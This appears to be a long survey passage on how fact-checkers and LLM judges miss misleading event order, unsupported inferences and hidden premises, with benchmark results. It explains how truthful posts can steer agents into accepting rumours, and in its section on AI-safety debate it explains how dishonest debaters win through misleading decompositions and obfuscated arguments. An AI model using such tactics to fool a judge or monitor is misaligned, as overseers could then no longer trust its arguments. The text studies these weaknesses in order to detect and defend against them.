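The measure is the number of event pairs in the wrong order divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose a factory fails a safety inspection (1), its manager resigns (2), a fire breaks out (3) and the owner sells the site (4). A retelling that begins with the fire has the order 3, 1, 2, 4. Four events make six pairs, and two are in the wrong order because the fire now comes before both the inspection and the resignation. The share is 2/6, or 0.33. A reader would think that the fire led to the failed inspection and the manager's resignation, but the inspection came first and may have been a warning.

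Zheng and colleagues call a text easy if the share is between 0.80 and 0.90, medium if it is between 0.55 and 0.65, hard if it is between 0.30 and 0.40, and extreme if it is between 0.05 and 0.15. The factory story would be hard. In an extreme text, only a few pairs are in the wrong order.

A low share makes the error harder to notice, but no less serious. Zheng and colleagues suggest using their method to check, for example, news reports about protests, where it matters whether the police acted before or after the protest began. Swapping those two events can reverse who seems responsible. If they are adjacent in a report of ten events, the swap affects only one of the 45 pairs, or about 0.02, which is below even the extreme range.

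Two annotators reviewed 200 of the reordered texts. At every difficulty level, they judged that at least 96% differed in meaning from the accurate summary and at least 98% kept the core events intact. They did not assess whether readers would draw a false conclusion about cause, so some of the texts may be wrong only about timing. The texts are machine-written, in English, and based on fiction, so the results may not carry over to misleading news or scientific summaries written by people.

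### Adding event order to the score

Zheng and colleagues also propose a scoring method, DoveScore, that checks the order of events as well as the facts. It works in four steps, with GPT-4o-mini carrying out the first three:

1. Split the answer into event facts, such as "Mike hit Amy", and descriptive facts, such as "Amy is a beautiful girl", which don't depend on order.
2. Check each fact against the source.
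3. Take the event facts that passed, and sort them once according to the source and once according to the answer.
4. Compare the two orders and combine the results.

Let $S_E$ be the share of event facts that passed, $S_D$ the share of descriptive facts that passed, and $\alpha$ the share of all facts that are events. The event-order score, $S_{EO}$, is 1 minus the share of pairs on which the two orders disagree. Then

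$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \cdot S_E \cdot S_{EO} + (1-\alpha)\cdot S_D$$

In the worked example, the misleading story about Amy also mentions that she is beautiful, which the source confirms. It has three event facts and one descriptive fact, all true, so $\alpha$ is 3/4 and both $S_E$ and $S_D$ are 1. The story puts the trip to the movies before the other two events instead of after them, so two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order and $S_{EO}$ is 1/3. The total is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4, or 0.5, while FActScore would give the same text 4/4.

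As with FActScore, one serious error barely lowers a long text's DoveScore. The news report with the protest and the police action swapped would still score 0.98 if every fact in it were true and described an event. Every pair counts equally, whether the swap changes who was to blame or only which of two unrelated meetings came first.

DoveScore also can't detect when a text falsely implies that one event caused another, if the events are in the right order. Suppose a city cuts its police budget in March and burglaries rise in April for some other reason. A text that puts those two facts next to each other suggests that the cut caused the rise, but it would still get a perfect score.

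### How well each method did

Zheng and colleagues report results as AUC (area under the curve). On this benchmark, AUC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen accurate text higher than a randomly chosen misleading one, with ties counting as half. As a percentage, an AUC of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
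| FActScore (separate claims) | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 53.92 | 54.06 | 53.77 | 54.11 | 53.96 |
| AlignScore (separate sentences) | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3-32B reading the whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

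FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini as its checker, did no better than guessing. The same model scored 64.23, almost 14 points higher, when given the whole text, so splitting removed information that the model could have used. Even 64.23 is a poor result, because it means the model would rate the misleading text higher in more than a third of comparisons.

Some of the scores above 50 probably have nothing to do with order. ROUGE-1 counts the individual words that a text shares with its source, so rearranging the events can't affect it. It still scored 54, probably because the accurate and misleading texts differ slightly in wording. AlignScore's results barely change with difficulty either, so its lead over FActScore may have the same explanation. Whole-text reading and DoveScore both do worse as the reordering becomes subtler, as you would expect if they respond to order.

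Zheng and colleagues emphasise DoveScore's lead of more than 8 points over existing methods that check small units, but that comparison is with AlignScore. DoveScore's lead is only 1.02 points over GPT-4o-mini when that model evaluates the whole text, and on the extreme texts DoveScore did slightly worse than both methods that evaluate the whole text.

Even this small lead may be partly due to the instructions. In their prompt for whole-text reading, Zheng and colleagues ask for a consistency rating from 1 to 5 and don't mention the order of events, whereas DoveScore has a step devoted to it. A whole-text reader told to look for events in the wrong order might well have matched DoveScore.

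DoveScore has a practical advantage over a rating of 2 out of 5 because it can show which events are out of order. But it has to put the events in order according to both the source and the answer, so the checker can no longer consider one short claim at a time. Being able to do so was part of what made splitting attractive for a weak checker.

There seem to be no published MontageLie results for the strongest models of 2026. Related tests suggest that event order was still hard for good models in 2025. In *BeDiscovER* (2025), models had to put shuffled sentences back in order. DeepSeek-R1-0528 was 74.9% accurate and Qwen3-32B 71.2%, and Qwen's accuracy fell to 68.6% when it reasoned first. This task differs from DoveScore's sorting step because it provides no source to compare with, but similar errors in that step would lower the scores of accurate texts.

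Models can check order separately from content if the task calls for it. *Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?* (2026) describes a language model that judged whether documents matched a timeline of about six statements. It rejected some documents because the order was wrong, even though they supported every statement. When the researchers changed one statement in each of 25 timelines, the model reversed its verdict in 86% of cases. But the change could affect the content as well as the order, so that figure doesn't measure sensitivity to order alone.

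### When the checker makes the leap

In the examples so far, the answer misleads its reader. Evidence can mislead a checker in the same way. The checker may connect several true passages when none of them justifies the connection, and so accept a claim that they don't support.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,090 rumours from Twitter about six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris and the Sydney café siege. Each model read a series of truthful posts, reported what it concluded, and then judged whether the posts supported a particular rumour. No single post was meant to establish the rumour, but twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5 (42.4%) and the small open model Qwen2.5-3B (55.4%).

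One of the rumours was that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack. The posts placed him at the scene near the start of the attack and later reported his death. The model reported a confidence of 0.92 in its reading of the posts, then combined these facts and accepted the rumour. It treated his early appearance in the story as evidence that he died first, but someone present at the start of an attack can die after other people.

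Another error came from combining facts that appeared together. Posts about the Sydney siege mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the model inferred that there were 13 hostages, although the posts didn't establish that everyone in the count was a hostage.

Hu and colleagues counted a claim as a "rumour" if the original dataset labelled it either false or unverified, so some rumours in this study could be true. A model that accepted an unverified claim may therefore have been right by luck. Its error was to treat the claim as established when the posts did not settle whether it was true.

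Memory of these events from training doesn't seem to be the main reason the models accepted the rumours, though it might have contributed. On a subset of 158 rumours, three open models accepted between 57% and 89% when they read the posts, and between 0% and 5.5% when they had the same instructions but no posts.

Combining several copies' judgements did little to correct the errors. Hu and colleagues had five copies of a model judge the same posts and took a majority vote. They also had a separate judge read the posts and the five copies' reports. Averaged over each family of models, acceptance stayed between 59.6% and 75.0% with the vote and between 57.7% and 69.5% with the judge. The copies all read the same posts, so they could all make the same unsupported inference. Step-by-step reasoning slightly raised acceptance in the two small models that Hu and colleagues tested on the Charlie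 Hebdo rumours.

Most of the fourteen models are old or small, but a study with images suggests that newer ones have a similar weakness. *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used authentic images with accurate captions and 544 claims that the original videos contradicted, so here every acceptance was a factual error. Six commercial models accepted an average of 61.9% of the claims, including 62.3% for GPT-6 Sol and 63.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. They accepted fewer than 1% without images and about 8% after seeing ordinary frames from the same videos, whether or not the frames were in chronological order. The errors therefore depended mainly on which facts appeared and what they suggested together, since random shuffling did little by itself.

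*VisualMontage* also includes a small detection test on sports footage. A detector that inspected one image at a time had an AUC of 51 at telling misleading sequences from ordinary ones, which is close to guessing. One that inspected the whole sequence had an AUC of 63, which is better but still unreliable. The task is different from MontageLie, but the results follow the same pattern.

### Asking whether any post supports the conclusion directly

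In the study of rumours, Hu and colleagues also tested a safeguard called Grounded Monitor. It separates two things that are easy to confuse: how strongly a set of posts suggests a conclusion, and whether any post supports it directly. GPT-4.1-mini compares each post with the conclusion and gives it one of four labels:

- **Grounds:** if the post is accurate, the conclusion must be true.
- **Abductive:** the post makes the conclusion more plausible but doesn't establish it.
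- **Undermines:** the post is evidence against the conclusion.
- **Irrelevant:** the post has no bearing on it.

Suppose there are $n$ posts, of which $n_g$ ground the conclusion, $n_a$ are abductive and $n_u$ undermine it. The monitor calculates how strongly the posts promote the conclusion:

$$\text{salience} = \frac{n_g + n_a - n_u}{\lceil n/2 \rceil}$$

The denominator is half the number of posts, rounded up, and the monitor limits the result to between 0 and 1. The monitor raises an alarm if salience is at least 0.5 and no post grounds the conclusion.

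Hu and colleagues use the example conclusion "The airport has closed." Posts about delayed flights, crowded terminals and stranded passengers make this plausible, but an open airport can have all three. If these are three of seven posts and the other four are irrelevant, salience is 3/4 and the monitor raises an alarm. If another post quotes an official notice that the airport has closed, that post grounds the conclusion and the monitor raises no alarm, though it doesn't check whether the notice is genuine.

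The alarm adds to the model's instructions a warning that none of the posts establishes the conclusion. With the monitor, the model can also answer "uncertain", which it couldn't before. Hu and colleagues tested four small open models on 158 rumours and 80 claims labelled true. They counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or declined to accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points, depending on the model. When they replaced the real names with fictional ones and generated new posts, it rose by 5.6 to 13.7 points.

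These gains are hard to interpret. Both "false" and "uncertain" count as correct for a rumour, and about two thirds of the claims were rumours, so a model that never accepted any claim would be right 66.4% of the time. With the monitor, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8% on the versions with fictional names, and every model scored lower with the real names. Some of the improvement may come from the models being more reluctant to accept any claim. The experiment also changed the warning and the available answers together, so it doesn't show how much the warning contributed.

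The monitor must be given the conclusion to test. Hu and colleagues supplied it, but a misleading answer may leave its conclusion unstated. To test the story about Amy, someone would first have to notice that it suggests she provoked Mike, then write that down as a claim.

### When a sound conclusion needs two posts

The rule has a more basic problem. Suppose one post reports that a plane was at 30,000 feet at noon, and another reports that the same plane was at 10,000 feet five minutes later. Together they show that the plane descended rapidly, at an average of 4,000 feet per minute. Neither post shows this alone, because a single altitude reading gives no rate of descent.

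Both posts are abductive under the monitor's definitions, because that label includes posts that would establish the conclusion only in combination. If there are two other posts, both irrelevant, salience is 2/2 and no post grounds the conclusion, so the monitor warns the model to treat the conclusion as unverified, even though it is sound.

The posts that place Merabet at the scene and report his death would get the same labels and trigger the same alarm. The alarm is correct for Merabet but wrong for the plane, and the monitor's rule cannot distinguish the two cases.

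The published results don't show how often this would happen. Only eight of the 80 true claims were interpretations of several facts, such as "the plane descended rapidly", which is too few to estimate an error rate. The monitor found direct support for two of the eight. In a separate experiment with artificial facts, three models accepted at least 96.8% of conclusions that followed from two or more stated links. Warnings could have made the models do worse on these cases, since they already handled them well, but Hu and colleagues did not test the monitor there.

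The monitor found a directly supporting post for only 38.8% of all 80 true claims, compared with 6.3% of the rumours. Some of the other true claims may have had good support from several posts together. Others may have had no adequate support, so "uncertain" would have been the right answer, although the scoring counts it as wrong. The scoring depends on whether a claim is true, not on whether the posts establish it, so the accuracy figures can't separate these cases.

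A better test would be whether the posts together guarantee the conclusion. For the plane, they do if both readings are accurate and refer to the same aircraft. The conclusion about Merabet also requires that nobody died before him, which no post states. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to identify the premises a conclusion needs, link each one to a post and check the steps between them, but they have not built this version.

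## How can the reasoning that connects claims be written down and checked?

To test whether several facts together establish a conclusion, a checker has to know which facts the conclusion rests on and what else the author assumed. It doesn't need this information when it can look up the conclusion itself. If an answer gives a bad reason for the size of Tokyo's population, for example, the checker can still look up the population. But if no trial of a new drug has counted strokes, the checker can't look up whether the drug prevents them. The argument is then the only support for the conclusion, so the checker can't verify the conclusion without checking how the facts lead to it.

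AI-written research reports often contain such conclusions. *ReportLogic* (2026), a method for evaluating these reports, counts even a well-organised report as a logical failure if its conclusions rest on "hidden inference rules".

### Writing down a missing link

Suppose an answer argues that a new drug lowers blood pressure, that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke, and that the drug therefore prevents strokes. A checker may find excellent evidence for the first two claims, but the conclusion could still be false. Years of high blood pressure might already have damaged the patients' arteries, so that lowering it now does little good. The drug might also cause strokes another way, such as by making blood clot more easily.

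Someone therefore has to write down what the argument assumes.

| Claim | In the answer? | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure. | Yes | A trial that measured blood pressure |
| High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke. | Yes | Studies that followed people with different blood pressures and ruled out other explanations |
| Lowering blood pressure by this much reduces the risk of stroke in patients like these. | No | Trials of other treatments that lowered blood pressure and counted strokes |
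| The drug doesn't raise the risk in some other way by as much. | No | Safety data on this drug |
| So the drug reduces the risk of stroke. | Yes | The claims above |

The unstated claims need different evidence from the stated ones, so a checker that searched only for evidence about the stated claims would probably miss what it needs for the unstated ones. If a trial of this drug had counted strokes, the checker could test the conclusion directly and would hardly need the other claims.

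A missing premise has to be specific enough to check. "More research is needed" is too vague, and "the drug works against strokes" assumes the conclusion. *FindLink* (2026), a system for assessing scientific connections, instructs its model to write conditions that are specific, testable and not circular, and never to infer a cause from a chain of correlations. Even if people who take the drug tend to have lower blood pressure, and people with lower blood pressure tend to have fewer strokes, people who take the drug may not have fewer strokes.

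The claims also have to fit together, however well supported each one is. The drug trial might have measured 30-year-olds for eight weeks, while the stroke studies followed pensioners for ten years. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) discusses this problem in arguments that combine separate tests of AI systems. It recommends recording exactly what each link starts from and arrives at, then comparing the records point by point.

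A checker may also be unsure how strong a link is. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), which concerns structured arguments that a system is safe, gives each link two estimates: how credible the conclusion is if the premise is true, and how credible it is if the premise is false. The paper uses a richer measure than a single probability, but for a premise $A$ and a conclusion $C$, the ordinary version is

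$$P(C) = P(A)\,P(C \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(C \mid \text{not } A)$$

Suppose a checker gives a 95% probability that a drug lowers blood pressure. It also gives a 60% probability that the drug reduces strokes if it lowers blood pressure, and 5% if it doesn't. The probability that the drug reduces strokes is then 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 57%. A score based only on the stated facts would be much higher.

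### When each step names its premises

Writers can make the links in an answer explicit by naming the claims that each step uses. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) presents 1,840 trees for grade-school science questions. Each tree leads from basic facts through intermediate conclusions to the answer, and each conclusion has to follow from the statements directly below it.

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a format in which a language model cites its premises as it reasons. A checker then sees one step with its cited premises and decides whether the step is valid. This keeps the main advantage of splitting an answer into claims, which is that a weak checker gets a small task, but the task now includes checking the reasoning.

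Most answers come without such citations. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, had models add them to finished solutions of maths problems. The premises $P_i$ of a step $s_i$ are earlier steps that are enough to verify it, with none to spare. If $F$ is 1 when a step can be verified from a set of premises and 0 when it can't, then

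$$F(s_i \mid P_i) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad F(s_i \mid P_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in P_i$$

The method then looks for three kinds of error:

1. **Mathematical errors.** The checker looks at the step alone.
2. **Logical errors.** The checker compares the step with its premises and nothing else.
3. **Accumulation errors.** A program follows the links and marks any step that is sound in itself but rests on a faulty one.

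The table shows the results on grade-school maths problems for four of the seven models. The baseline checker saw the whole solution up to the step it was checking. The last two columns cover only solutions that reached the right answer. A low figure there means the checker rejected many good steps.

| Checker | All solutions: full context | All solutions: premises only | Right answers: full context | Right answers: premises only |
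|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 91.9% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4% | 81.9% | 98.6% | 94.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1% | 80.6% | 100% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 79.8% | 98.3% | 99.8% |

Accuracy rose in 27 of 28 combinations of seven models and four datasets. It fell only for the smallest Llama model on competition problems, from 60.2% to 54.9%. That model gained least from the method and became much more likely to reject correct work. This matters for split-and-verify, which often relies on a weak checker.

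The improvement could also have more than one cause. The baseline used a single prompt to choose among all the error types, whereas the new method used separate prompts, and a program for accumulation errors. GPT-4o's accuracy on accumulation errors rose from 13.2% to 44.9% on grade-school solutions with wrong final answers, and some of that gain probably comes from the program rather than the shorter context.

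Marking every later step as faulty is also crude if the checker is unsure about a premise. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) describes ARES, a method that checks each step against many combinations of earlier claims and averages the verdicts. The probability that ARES includes an earlier conclusion in a combination is equal to that conclusion's score for how well its own premises supported it. Twenty earlier claims can be combined in more than a million ways, so ARES tests only a sample.

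### Keeping a claim only with the claims it depends on

In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues used links between claims to decide which parts of an answer to show. They call an ordered list of claims coherently factual if a reader can deduce each claim from the claims before it, the question and an accepted body of knowledge. What counts as accepted depends on the question. A solution can normally use the fact that the square root of 2 is irrational, but not if the task is to prove it.

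One example is a solution that finds the slope of a line in two ways, sets the two expressions equal and solves for an unknown. An older filter, which scored each claim independently, deleted the second expression but kept the step that begins "Setting these equal". The remaining claims were true, but a reader could no longer follow the reasoning.

The new filter works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 splits the solution into claims, and GPT-4o draws a graph with arrows from each claim to those that depend on it.
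2. GPT-4 writes five other solutions to the same problem. A claim gets a higher risk score if fewer of them contain it.
3. The filter removes every claim whose risk is above a threshold, and then every claim that depends, directly or indirectly, on a removed one.
4. The researchers set the threshold with solutions that people have labelled, so that a chosen share of filtered solutions will be coherently factual.

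If the acceptable error rate is $\alpha$, the method guarantees that

$$P(\text{the filtered solution is coherently factual}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee holds on average, for new problems that resemble the labelled ones. It doesn't require the graphs to be correct, because human labels are used to measure how often the filter's output is wrong. But a filter could meet the guarantee by deleting everything, so the number of claims it keeps matters just as much. On competition maths problems, the filter kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% factuality, and nearly 90% of them at 85% factuality.

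The surviving claims were also more useful to a model. GPT's solutions to these problems were wrong 28% of the time. When GPT completed solutions shortened by the new filter, set to a 5% target error rate, it was wrong 10% of the time, compared with 26% for the older filter.

However, an error-free output may no longer include the final answer. With a 10% target error rate, only 64% of error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the older filter.

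An ordinary arrow also can't show whether a conclusion needs all its premises or just one. The claim that a plane descended rapidly needs both altitude readings. If two independent trials each establish a claim, it needs only one of them. But if the graph has arrows from both trials and one turns out to be flawed, the filter will delete the claim too.

Coherent factuality also doesn't test whether the author gave the right reason. Rubin-Toles and colleagues acknowledge that their definition accepts unrelated statements as long as they are consistent. The two facts about Mount Fuji and Tokyo would therefore both pass.

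The method suits step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers tried it on FActScore's biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, because the facts in a biography mostly don't depend on one another. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies the same definition to scientific text, which is closer to the drug example.

### Can a checker trust the declared premises?

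A program can catch the simplest mistakes in a list of premises. In *Prove What You Can* (2026), a model lists the support for each claim it derives, and a program checks that every cited item exists and that no claim circularly supports itself. If the list is faulty, the model gets one chance to repair it. Two of 4,085 runs still had an invalid list afterwards.

It is harder to check whether the cited premises are sufficient. *LogicTrack* (2026) describes a system that runs this check while a model is still reasoning. Another model translates each new step into formal logic, and a solver (a program that applies fixed logical rules) tests whether the step follows from the premises cited for it.

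Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, ran a similar test on logic puzzles for which human annotators had written out each reasoning step and cited its premises. Of the 1,305 steps that a solver could test, 230 (17.6%) did not follow from the premises cited, but 191 of those 230 did follow when the solver had all the premises in the puzzle.

Most of the failures were therefore incomplete citations. In one puzzle, the conclusion is that some German politician belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The annotator cited the premise that lists Heinrich Schmidt's memberships, but not the one that identifies him as a German politician.

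Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 steps by hand. They attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to the translation into logic and seven to errors in the dataset. One annotator started from the statement that a Harry Styles song is not both from the 12th century and classical music that Max listens to, and concluded that it is neither. This doesn't follow, because the statement allows one of the two to be true.

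The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers left out more than half of the puzzles, which had no usable formal version. But the two-stage test takes little effort and separates poor citation from poor reasoning. A checker tests each step against its declared premises, then tests it again with all the premises only if it fails.

Unlike most puzzles, the drug argument doesn't include everything needed to check it. Giving the checker every claim in that answer wouldn't help, because the answer is missing the claim about what happens when blood pressure falls.

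### Why not test every pair of claims?

A checker could avoid relying on the author by testing every possible link. For $n$ claims, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If each claim in a 43-claim answer comes with a list of its premises, there are at most 43 steps to test. Without those lists, a checker would have to test 903 pairs of claims. Even that wouldn't be enough, because some conclusions need two premises at once, as with the plane's altitude readings, and the 43 claims form 12,341 groups of three.

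The extra work can also make the result worse. Mukherjee and colleagues compared asking a model for all of a step's premises at once with asking about each earlier step separately. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o found more of the true premises when asked about each step separately (99.0% instead of 93.7%), but the share of its selections that were right fell from 89.4% to 75.3%. The models often selected steps that mattered only indirectly.

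Declaring links removes most of this work, but undeclared links still go unchecked. If a text mentions a cut in the police budget next to a rise in burglaries, readers may infer that the cut caused the rise, even though the author never declared that link. Neither DoveScore nor Grounded Monitor would find it on its own. *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments* (2026) warns that proofs have the same problem, since a complete list of the numbered items doesn't show that the list of implicit dependencies is complete.

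Scoring declared links could also give authors a reason to hide them. If a failed "because" lowers the score and an implied one doesn't, a model trained on the score may learn to leave out the word. Treating any claim that has neither outside evidence nor declared premises as unsupported would partly fix this. The conclusion in the drug answer would then need evidence or stated premises, but the rule wouldn't help with the burglaries, since both facts have evidence of their own.

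### When the checker has to reconstruct the link

If the author hasn't stated a link, the checker has to work it out. *CHECKWHY* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) provides a dataset for testing this with causal claims. One claim is that military crises lowered the purity of the silver in Roman coins. To check it, a model needs the steps in between: the crises caused a financial crisis, the state responded by issuing more money, and the coins therefore contained less silver.

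GPT-4 wrote most of the evidence and the chains of reasoning, and people edited them. Some chains support the claim, and others refute it by leading to an opposite effect. The researchers also mixed in misleading passages on similar subjects. They then tested GPT-4 on "supports" or "refutes" questions with different amounts of help.

| What GPT-4 received | Correct verdicts | Valid chains of reasoning |
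|---|---|---|
| The starting evidence | 62.5% | Not asked for one |
| The starting evidence and the finished chain | 72.8% | Not asked for one |
| All the evidence, in no order | 72.5% | 62.2% |
| The starting evidence, with instructions to build the chain | 57.0% | 57.8% |

Si and colleagues conclude that showing a model the structure of an argument helps it verify causal claims. But GPT-4 did almost as well when it was given all the evidence but not the finished chain of reasoning, so much of the benefit may come from having the intermediate facts rather than seeing how they connect. When GPT-4 had to supply the missing steps itself, it did worse than when it gave a verdict without those steps.

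These scores show whether a model agrees with the chain behind each label, and that chain isn't always what happened in history. GPT-4 is also an old model, so newer ones may reconstruct links better.

The link in the silver example turned out to be sound. *MISSCI* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) studied unsound links. The researchers used articles by professional fact-checkers to collect 184 false health claims, each citing a real scientific publication. For each claim, annotators wrote down an accurate finding from the publication and the false premises needed to get from the finding to the claim.

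For example, a study in which chloroquine reduced coronavirus infection was cited to support the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. But the study tested cells rather than people, and it used the virus that causes SARS rather than the one that causes COVID-19. It supports the claim only if results in cells hold for patients and the two viruses respond in the same way. A checker that looked only at the finding, which is accurate, would miss both assumptions.

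The arguments had an average of 2.4 such gaps. The researchers gave GPT-4 the claim, the finding and the passage that exposes a gap, and asked it to write the false premise and choose the type of fallacy from a list of nine. Its first choice of fallacy was right for 31.7% of the gaps, and for at least one gap in 57.1% of the arguments. When given a false premise written by a person, it chose the right fallacy 73.8% of the time.

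Writing the link down seems to make the error much easier to recognise, though some of the improvement may arise because annotators wrote each premise to illustrate one fallacy. In a small human evaluation, 86.7% of the premises GPT-4 wrote with its better prompt would have filled the gap in the reasoning, but it also named the fallacy correctly in only 50.3% of cases. For fact-checking, the premise matters more than the fallacy's name, because a checker can search for evidence about whether SARS and COVID-19 respond to the same drugs.

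All the claims in this test were false, however, and GPT-4 was asked to find the fallacy. A model asked to do this may also find one in a sound argument. Glockner and colleagues note that a usable system would first have to decide whether there is a fallacy. It would also have to find the relevant passage in the publication, which the annotators did for GPT-4 by summarising the fact-checkers' articles.

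Models can also add premises that an argument doesn't need. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) reports that 32.2% of the reconstructions in its dataset contained a premise that wasn't used to prove the conclusion, so the system uses a solver to remove such premises. In the drug example, the claim that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke is unnecessary once the argument states that lowering blood pressure reduces strokes. Keeping it would give the checker more to verify and could make a sound argument fail.

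### Letting an opponent dispute the step

Another way to find a weak link is to give someone an incentive to look for it. In AI safety research, "debate" is a contest in which two experts, or two copies of an AI system, argue for different answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people debated tricky physics questions. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one.

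Dishonest debaters often won by breaking a problem down in the wrong way and then making claims that were each true. They were deliberately exploiting the same weakness that split-and-verify has. The rules made this tactic more effective by narrowing each debate to a single claim, because an honest debater had to choose one claim to attack and none of them was false.

The researchers therefore let debaters object to the overall structure of an argument as well as to individual claims. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a later version in which every round includes an extra question about which answer is better, given the claims made so far. In the drug debate, the honest side could accept both facts about blood pressure, choose this question, and spend the next round arguing that the facts don't show that the drug leads to fewer strokes.

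A bad link can also go unnoticed when a term changes meaning between claims. Suppose a debater argues that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. When asked to list them, the debater gives 2, 3 and 5 for the lower range and 5 and 7 for the upper. Both counts are correct if "between" includes the endpoints, but adding them counts 5 twice, and there are only four primes between 0 and 10. Glockner and colleagues found the same problem in claims about vaccines, where "spike protein" refers to the virus's protein in the study and the vaccine's in the conclusion.

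Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination. The opponent can question a copy of the debater from the moment it made the statement, before it knew which part of the argument the opponent would attack. The debater then has to keep to one meaning or give inconsistent answers that the opponent can quote. Language models are easy to copy in this way, but the human experiments had to use approximations such as teams of two.

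These rules depend on the honest side knowing which step to dispute. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument so long that both sides know it contains a mistake but neither can find it. In their simplified example, a very large number is known to have prime factors, and the dishonest debater claims that it has none below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number.

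*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes rules that reject an argument unless the debater can break it down in a stable way, which roughly means that small changes in the estimated probabilities of the parts don't overturn the conclusion. The rules can't distinguish true conclusions from false ones when the breakdown is unstable, so they reject both. An honest debater needs to find only one stable breakdown, but some true conclusions may not have one.

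### Where can a checker stop?

Every method in this section turns a hidden link into a written claim, and it is fair to ask what links the new claim to the conclusion. Lewis Carroll raised this problem in 1895 in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. The Tortoise accepts two statements about a triangle:

- **A:** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

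But the Tortoise doesn't yet accept **Z**, that the two sides are equal. Achilles asks him to accept another statement, **C**: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. He first wants a statement **D**: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later, Achilles is still adding statements of this kind to his notebook.

The usual lesson is that a rule for drawing conclusions can't be one more premise. At some point, the reader has to apply a rule instead of writing it down. A checker that required a written justification for every link would never finish.

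The missing premise in the drug argument, "Lowering blood pressure by this much reduces the risk of stroke", is still worth stating because a trial could show that it is false. Carroll's statement C only repeats that the conclusion follows. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments with unstated parts, notes that adding "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion" makes any argument valid. Adding it would make even the argument about Mount Fuji and Tokyo valid. A checker can therefore keep adding premises as long as evidence could confirm or refute each one, and stop when the next one would only restate the step.

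The remaining step still requires a judgement about whether the conclusion follows. A solver makes that judgement by applying fixed rules, which works only if someone has translated the claims into logic correctly. In the entailment trees, a conclusion is accepted if it is one that "a person would typically infer". In a debate, the argument stops when neither side wants to dispute anything further or when the rounds run out.

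The right stopping point also depends on who is checking. Rubin-Toles and colleagues leave "deducible" undefined because a step obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) describes a system that can fill the same gap with one, two or three intermediate steps. A weak checker will usually need more steps, but each one is another chance for it to make a mistake. If a checker is right about each step 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge all 20 steps of an argument correctly only about 82% of the time.

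## Does a valid derivation from true premises rule out a misleading answer?

A conclusion validly derived from true premises is true, but it may still lead readers to believe something false. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that this is a predictable weakness of systems that accept any claim they can derive from verified facts.

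### How a valid step can mislead

Their main example starts with the verified fact that tariffs for France will go up 10%. The system then has to check the claim "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%." In logic, "A or B" is true whenever A is true, so the claim passes. But most readers would conclude that other European countries might face higher tariffs too, and the evidence gives no reason to think so. Psychologists explain this by saying that people picture an "or" statement as a set of possibilities that are all still open, and so accept "possibly B", which doesn't follow in standard logic.

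The same fact also supports "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%." In standard logic, "if B, then A" is false only when B is true and A is false. Here A is true, so the sentence counts as true even if interest rates have nothing to do with tariffs. Readers tend to hear "if" as "only if", which linguists call conditional perfection, and would conclude that a cut in interest rates would prevent the increase. An importer who believed this might wait for a rate cut that would not stop the increase.

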